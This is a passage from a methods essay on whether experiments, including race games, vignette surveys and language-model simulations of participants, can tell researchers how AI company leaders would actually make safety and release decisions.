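Recruiting experts would solve only some of these problems. Expertise matters when a choice depends on specialist knowledge, such as how to tell whether a safety test is credible, but it may matter less when the choice depends on a motive most people share, such as the wish to beat a rival. An AI researcher who plays a president is also a layperson in that role. Specialists may also have read so many warnings about AI races that they act out what they have read.

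A short experiment could test whether expertise matters. Researchers could give company staff and members of the public the same release decision and tell a random half of each group that a rival is close behind. Staff might release the model less often than the public overall, yet respond just as strongly to the rival. The public's answers could then be used to estimate how competition affects staff, but not how often staff release models.

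### Do participants believe it?

An elaborate setup helps only if participants believe in it. Students who doubted that the mice would be shocked were choosing between two uncertain outcomes, and they may also have wondered what the experimenter hoped to see. A similar problem arises if participants suspect that a donation will never reach the charity or that they will never get their bonus.

Experimental economists have a strong norm against lying to participants, and some of their journals reject studies that break it. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, gives two reasons for the norm. Participants who suspect a lie may behave differently, which undermines the results. Those who later discover one become less trusting, which harms other researchers' experiments. The second problem is particularly serious online, where the same people take part in many studies. The norm concerns false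 statements rather than omissions, which researchers can hardly avoid, such as not telling one group what they told another.

Collins criticises two practices in research on AI advice. One is to write the answers by hand and present them as an AI system's. Buçinca and colleagues did this in a 2021 experiment on replacing ingredients in meals, to control the type and frequency of the errors. The other is to misdescribe a real system. Rastogi and colleagues wanted people to rely too much on a model, so they told participants it was 85% accurate, although it was right in only 66.5% of the test cases. They also chose practice cases in which it matched the claimed accuracy.

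The false accuracy figure changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a participant working alone is right 75% of the time and can't tell which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Following the AI's advice would be sensible if it were right 85% of the time, as the researchers said, but is a mistake at its actual accuracy of 66.5%. A participant who believes the researchers and follows the advice has reasoned well from false information. A study that counts this as overtrust in AI may instead be measuring participants' trust in the researchers.

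Psychologists reply that many experiments require deception. Researchers aren't allowed to set fire to a building to see whether people will follow a robot, and people who know that a fire is staged aren't making the decision researchers want to study. Avoiding deception can also limit the questions researchers ask. Economists often use real statistical models, for example to predict students' grades, but Collins concedes that such tasks cover only a small part of what people might want AI to do.

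The psychologists' reply is weaker where researchers can run the study without deceiving participants. Bostyn followed the fake shocks to mice with real shocks to human volunteers, and Colman and colleagues redirected real meals. Collins praises a team that trained a real system to classify abusive online comments. Researchers who need to show particular errors could select them from a real system's record and tell participants that the cases were selected. In surveys, Brutger and colleagues' results suggest that researchers often gain little by presenting an invented scenario as real.

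Researchers who deceive participants can ask them afterwards whether they believed the story, but excluding the sceptics may leave groups that are no longer alike. If a humanlike robot is more convincing than a plain one, for example, excluding sceptics would remove more people from the group with the plain robot.

### Replacing the participants

Some researchers now also replace the participants with a large language model. They give the model details about a person, such as age, gender and education, and ask how that person would respond in an experiment. Using the model's prediction in place of a person's choice adds a second substitution, since the experiment already uses a toy decision in place of the real one.

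Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine when such predictions can support conclusions about people. In one comparison they discuss, covering 156 studies, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. A model with both rates would report an effect about equally often whether or not the human study had found one, so its answer would be almost worthless as evidence. Models also tended to exaggerate effect sizes and did worse on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

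Predictions that are right on average can still be wrong about differences between groups. Suppose left-wing and right-wing people would each give £10 to a charity, but a model predicts £11 for the left and £9 for the right. If the groups are equally large, the predicted overall average is exactly right, but the predicted £2 difference between the groups doesn't exist.

Hullman and colleagues explain that two conditions would justify using a model's answers as if they came from people. The model must not have seen the relevant scenarios in training, and its errors must not distort the researcher's estimate. Trolley problems probably fail the first condition for most models, because so much has been written about them. The second condition is hard to verify without the human data the model was supposed to replace. Models can still help with planning, for instance by finding confusing instructions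 before a researcher recruits anyone.

For firmer conclusions, Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines predictions with answers from real people. The researcher surveys a sample of people, has the model predict those same people's answers, and then has it predict answers for a much larger simulated group. One method estimates the population average as

human average − λ × (model's average for the sample − model's average for the larger group).

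The weight λ determines how much the predictions count, and the researcher sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 40% of 500 people would approve the release of a risky AI system. The language model predicts 52% approval among those people and 50% among 10,000 simulated ones. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 40 − (52 − 50) = 38%. The model overestimates approval by 12 points in the sample, but this error largely cancels because it affects both predicted averages. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the sample happened to have slightly too many people inclined to approve. If the predictions contain no useful information, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate stays near 40%.

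The method requires that the real and simulated people represent the same population, or that the researcher can reweight them so they do. The model's training data must not include the study's answers, and the human sample must be large enough to estimate the model's errors reliably. A researcher with that many participants may have little need for the model.

So far, the gains have been modest. In one study, researchers added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been, so the margin of error shrank by at most about 6%.

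Calibration can correct a prediction of what people would choose in an experiment, but the corrected prediction is still about the simplified decision. Calibration also requires answers from the kind of people being studied. Some scholars hope that language models will make it easier to study elites, who are hard to recruit. But without answers from AI executives, a researcher cannot correct a model's predictions about them.

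## How can one test whether a result carries over?

A researcher can test whether a result carries over to a real decision in five steps:

1. State the target decision.
2. Say whether the claim is that an effect exists, that it runs in a certain direction or that it has a certain size.
3. List the differences between the experiment and the target decision that could change the effect.
4. Vary as many of those differences as possible in further experiments.
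5. Compare the result with real behaviour, where any record of it exists.

Suppose a well-designed race game has shown that players make more unsafe choices when they fall behind. An effect is a difference between two situations, so the target has to include both. For example, the target could be how a company's leaders vote on releasing a risky model when a competitor is a month ahead, compared with how they vote when it is a month behind.

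If the researcher claims only that the effect exists in the game, the remaining steps are unnecessary. She needs them if she claims that leaders would also vote for release more often when behind, or says how much more often.

### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Methodologists commonly sort the differences that matter into people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The table applies this to the race and the vote.

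| | In the game | In the vote | Why the effect of falling behind might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid volunteers | Leaders of an AI company | People who reach the top of a competitive industry may mind losing more |
| Treatment | The screen shows the rival's exact lead | Leaders hear rumours and see a competitor's announcements | Leaders may not believe that they are behind |
| Outcome | A click that risks the player's own bonus | A release that could injure strangers | Leaders may refuse to gamble with other people's safety, or may take more risks because others bear the harm |
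| Context | No regulator, no board, two minutes to choose | Regulators, a board and weeks of argument | Leaders may have to justify the decision afterwards |

A difference belongs on the list only if it could change the effect, and not merely how often people choose the risky option.

People are the easiest of the four to adjust for, because researchers can measure age, training or experience and reweight their results. Treatments and outcomes are harder to correct afterwards. If every player risked their own bonus, researchers cannot use reweighting to work out how they would have behaved with somebody else's money.

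### Varying what can be varied

A researcher could put a charity's donation at risk in half of the games, ask half of the players to justify their choices to a panel, and give half a button for delaying. Randomising each feature separately, which gives eight versions of the game, is better than changing all three together because it lets the researcher tell which change altered the effect. With 1,600 players, each version would have only 200, but the researcher could still compare all 800 players who faced the panel with the 800 who didn't.

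These versions support a claim about the real vote only if the effect in the vote lies between the smallest and largest effects in the experiments. If it does, and falling behind increases unsafe choices in every version, then it must increase them in the vote too. Researchers should therefore include versions in which they expect the effect to be especially weak as well as ones in which they expect it to be strong.

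Young (2019) used this approach to test whether fear stops people from opposing an authoritarian government. In Zimbabwe in 2015, 671 opposition supporters described either something that frightened them or something that relaxed them. Young couldn't ethically send them to opposition meetings, so she asked about imagined acts of dissent with different levels of risk, and also offered them a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Fear reduced dissent, but this result carries over to the most dangerous acts of protest only if the effect on those acts lies within the range she measured.

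Researchers can use a partial conjunction test to check whether an effect is present in at least a certain number of versions of an experiment. Requiring a statistically significant effect in every version can be too strict, since one version may fall short of significance by chance. The researcher first calculates a p-value for each version, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. To test for an effect in at least r of K versions, she takes the r-th smallest p-value and multiplies it by K − r + 1. Suppose four versions give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.20. The combined p-value for an effect in at least three versions is 2 × 0.012 = 0.024, which is good evidence, but for an effect in all four it is 0.20, which is not.

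Results are hard to extend to AI catastrophe because the real stakes are far outside the range that experiments can test. For example, imagined results might show that falling behind raises the share of unsafe choices by 20 percentage points when the prize is £2, 14 points at £20 and 8 points at £200. The effect shrinks by 6 points each time the prize grows tenfold. If that trend continued, the effect would disappear before the prize reached £20,000, but it could just as well level off at £200. Researchers couldn't find out which would happen using prizes they could afford.

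Varying the design is useful even when no particular real decision is of interest. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) describes a study in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of participants to a range of designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. If that figure is right, the uncertainty about what a new design would find is nearly twice the uncertainty reported for a single study, because the two sources combine as √(1 + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9.

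*Sign congruence, external validity and replication* shows that even minor differences in design between a study and its replication can introduce a discrepancy, and that the problem grows with the number of studies. If a second team runs the race with executives, rewrites the instructions and finds no effect, the new instructions may be the reason, rather than the change of participants.

### Calculating the effect in another population

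If an effect differs between groups of people, and the researcher has measured it in each group, she can calculate what it would be in a population with a different mixture of groups. This is the simplest form of transport. She takes the effect in each group, multiplies it by that group's share of the target population, and adds up the results:

target effect = sum over groups z of [effect(z) × target share of z].

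Suppose falling behind raises unsafe choices by 20 percentage points among people who answer to nobody, and by 5 points among people who must account for their decisions. In a sample in which 90% are unaccountable, the average effect is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points.

If only 10% of the people who make the real decision are unaccountable, the effect among them would be

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points.

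Nothing was wrong with the experiment, but anyone who applied its average to the real decision would overstate the effect almost threefold.

The calculation assumes that accountable people in the sample respond like accountable people in the target population. A shop manager who reports to an owner may not respond like a chief executive who could face a court, though both count as accountable. The calculation adjusts only for the mixture of people, so it also assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the rest of the setting either stay the same or make no difference to the effect within each group.

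A transported estimate can also be imprecise, because the target population may consist mostly of people who were rare in the sample. With 1,000 participants, 100 of them accountable, and half of each group randomly placed behind a rival, the margin of error on the sample's estimate of 18.5 points would be at most about 6 points either way. The margin on the transported estimate of 6.5 points could be as large as 18 points, since nearly all of that estimate depends on the 100 accountable people, and the researcher then couldn't be confident even of the effect's direction. Recruiting 500 people from each group would reduce that margin to about 8 points.

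If the sample contains no accountable people, the researcher can't use the formula. She knows that the unaccountable tenth of the target population contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, but not what the other nine tenths contribute. If falling behind made accountable people 3 points less likely to choose the unsafe option, perhaps because they expected extra scrutiny, the overall effect would reverse direction, to 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 points. She can assume that accountable people respond in the same direction as the others but no more strongly, which puts the effect between 2 and 20 points. But the direction then depends on an assumption the experiment hasn't tested.

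Research on AI catastrophe is usually in this position. No sample includes people who have made a choice they believed might kill millions, so there is no estimated effect for them to put into the formula. Researchers could randomly require some players to justify themselves to a panel, which would provide an estimate for a mild form of accountability. That would be better than no estimate, although half an hour with a panel of strangers is a poor substitute for a criminal trial.

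### Survey answers and Swiss votes

The most direct test is to compare an experiment with real decisions of the same kind. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and accepted or rejected them by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to check how well survey experiments identify the reasons behind real choices.

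In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens drawn at random from the same municipalities, and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each person judged imaginary applicants in ten tasks. The researchers randomly varied the applicants' sex, age, country of origin, education, language skills, integration and years in Switzerland. These attributes were similar to the details on the leaflets.

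They also randomly assigned people to one of five designs. Some people read a paragraph about each applicant (a vignette), while others saw the details in a table (a conjoint experiment). Applicants appeared either one at a time or in pairs, and one group with paired tables had to choose between the two applicants instead of accepting or rejecting each. Later, the researchers gave this forced-choice design to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

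In the real votes, the applicant's origin had the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by only about 3 points. The next table shows how closely each design matched the real votes across 21 such effects.

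| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real votes | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | Not possible |
| Two applicants, paragraph | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
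| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | Not possible |

Hainmueller and colleagues used each survey to predict how likely voters were to reject each actual applicant. They then correlated these predictions with those from a model fitted to the real votes.

The average errors look small in every row, but they are a lenient test because most of the 21 effects were close to zero. If three effects were 17 points and the other 18 were 1 point, a survey that showed no effects would have an average error of only 3.3 points, despite missing the discrimination entirely. The single paragraph came close to this, showing no statistically significant effect of origin, while the paired table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly.

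The single paragraph was also the design that looked most like the leaflets, so looking realistic didn't make it accurate. Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired designs worked better because people paid more attention. People who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on the tasks and were less likely to accept everyone. Accepting every applicant hides any preference between them, which would explain why the effect of origin was weakest where people most often accepted everyone.

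All the designs were poor at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. The paired table, which was the best design, got the effects roughly right but predicted that voters would reject 21% of applicants, when they actually rejected 37%.

The poor results from the university are more worrying for research on AI. Students and staff penalised German and Austrian applicants but not Turkish or Yugoslav ones, so their survey got the most important finding wrong. One of the groups of voters took a survey with the same design, which suggests that the difference came from who was surveyed. Many AI experiments recruit whoever is available online. Other researchers have found that such samples often give the same survey results as representative ones, but both could still differ from real behaviour.

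The Swiss comparison has its own weaknesses. More than ten years separated the votes from the survey, although other polls suggest that attitudes to immigration had changed little. The analysis also assumes that voters knew only what was in the leaflet, but in a small municipality some must have known the applicant personally.

It was also an unusually favourable case. Voters and survey participants did nearly the same thing, judging a stranger from a short description, and a secret ballot places almost no burden on the voter. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, note that studies comparing vignettes with observed actions have produced highly varied results, and propose a framework based on norms and costs to explain when the two agree. An AI vignette is probably most trustworthy when the real decision is also a private judgement that places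 little burden on the person making it, such as a vote on a law about AI. Ordering a military strike or delaying a product worth billions is not private, and it places a much heavier burden on the person deciding.

### The dispute over laboratory behaviour

Economists have argued for two decades about whether games played for money predict behaviour elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, warned that such games can give a misleading picture of how generous and fair people are. They described a person's satisfaction with an action as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

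U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of the social norm against the action, and s the degree to which other people are watching. M is the moral cost or benefit, and W is the value of the money. If people are watched more closely in a laboratory than in a market, s is higher in the laboratory, so selfish actions carry a greater moral cost and people behave better than they would in the market.

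In one experiment they cite, people could share $10 with a stranger. Of 48 participants, 22 gave at least $3 under the usual conditions. When even the experimenter couldn't find out what anyone had given, only 12 of 77 gave that much, though other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the typical gift from 40% to 20% of the money. People also gave little when they could take money from the stranger, perhaps because giving nothing was no longer the meanest thing they could do.

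Their most direct comparison comes from List's work with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, even though they could have cheated. List then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, buyers who paid more got better cards only when they could have the quality checked and might come back. The dealers' apparent fairness seems to have come mostly from concern for their reputation.

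*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) discusses a reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who defended laboratory experiments. Much like Mook, Camerer argued that most experiments seek general principles and needn't resemble one particular market. He also argued that laboratory results had generally held up when researchers deliberately matched the experiment to the outside setting.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Levitt and List accepted that an artificial setting can cleanly test a theory, and that experiments can give a first understanding of what causes a behaviour. They also thought a laboratory estimate was better than none if the researcher had a theory of how it was biased. Their strongest examples show effects shrinking outside the laboratory, which is mainly an objection to claims about an effect's size. The card dealer example comes closer to challenging claims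 about direction too, because the dealers' fairness almost disappeared when they had no reputation to protect.

List has since defended laboratory experiments, arguing that they and field experiments answer different questions and that a research programme needs both. In a laboratory, researchers can enforce the conditions that a theory requires. A field experiment whose participants don't know about it avoids the distortions caused by volunteering and being watched, but it measures behaviour only in the market where it takes place. Nobody can run such an experiment on the release of dangerous AI models, so researchers can't combine the two methods there as List recommends.

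Knowing the direction of a bias can still help. People cheat on die rolls even when a researcher has the true numbers, so the experiment may understate how much they would cheat in private. It could overstate how much they would cheat on a tax return, where they face the threat of punishment. For AI companies, the direction is unclear under Levitt and List's model. Company leaders are under more scrutiny than an anonymous player, which should make them more careful about harming others. They also have far more money at stake, which strengthens both the financial incentive to take risks and the moral incentive to avoid harm.

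### The race game and AI companies in 2026

Real AI companies sometimes reveal how they respond to one another. Two events in 2026 are relevant to what Fernández Domingos and Han concluded about falling behind and reacting to a rival.

In February, Anthropic revised its policy on when it would pause development for safety reasons. A pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles a player who will choose SAFE only when ahead. In September, after Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI pledged to do the same. This looks like a player copying a rival's last move, in this case a safe one.

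The policy is better evidence than the game that competition affects a company's reasoning, because a company wrote it about its own decisions. But like a participant's answer to a vignette, it describes a choice in circumstances that may never arise, in this case what Anthropic would do. A company may also have reasons to blame its competitors for a decision it would have made anyway. OpenAI's pledge is also a promise, so it is weaker evidence of the company's conduct than whether evaluators get access to everything they need.

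It is also hard to know what caused either decision. OpenAI explicitly offered to match Anthropic, so it was responding to Anthropic at least in part. But both companies also faced worried employees and public concern about their models. Either pressure could have led OpenAI to accept outside evaluators without Anthropic's example, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

Cases like these show what a mechanism would look like in a real company, but they can't validate it, because they would be almost as likely if the mechanism were weak. Suppose someone thinks falling behind is equally likely to have a strong effect or almost no effect on companies' safety decisions. They would expect an 80% chance of seeing a policy like Anthropic's if the effect is strong and a 60% chance if there is almost no effect, since a company might also write one to please investors. Seeing the policy should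 then raise their confidence in a strong effect only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). Even that increase would be too large if they had looked for events that resembled the game and ignored the rest, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training a new model, which doesn't fit a simple story about racing.

A proper test would need many decisions and a prediction made in advance. Researchers could record how long companies plan to test each model before release, then check whether the companies shorten those tests when a competitor unexpectedly launches a better model. The timing of a surprise launch isn't random, but it has less to do with the safety of the models that other companies are already testing. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which launches count as surprises, and people who don't know the launch dates should judge how thorough each test was. The researchers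 would also need the companies' original testing plans, which companies seldom publish.
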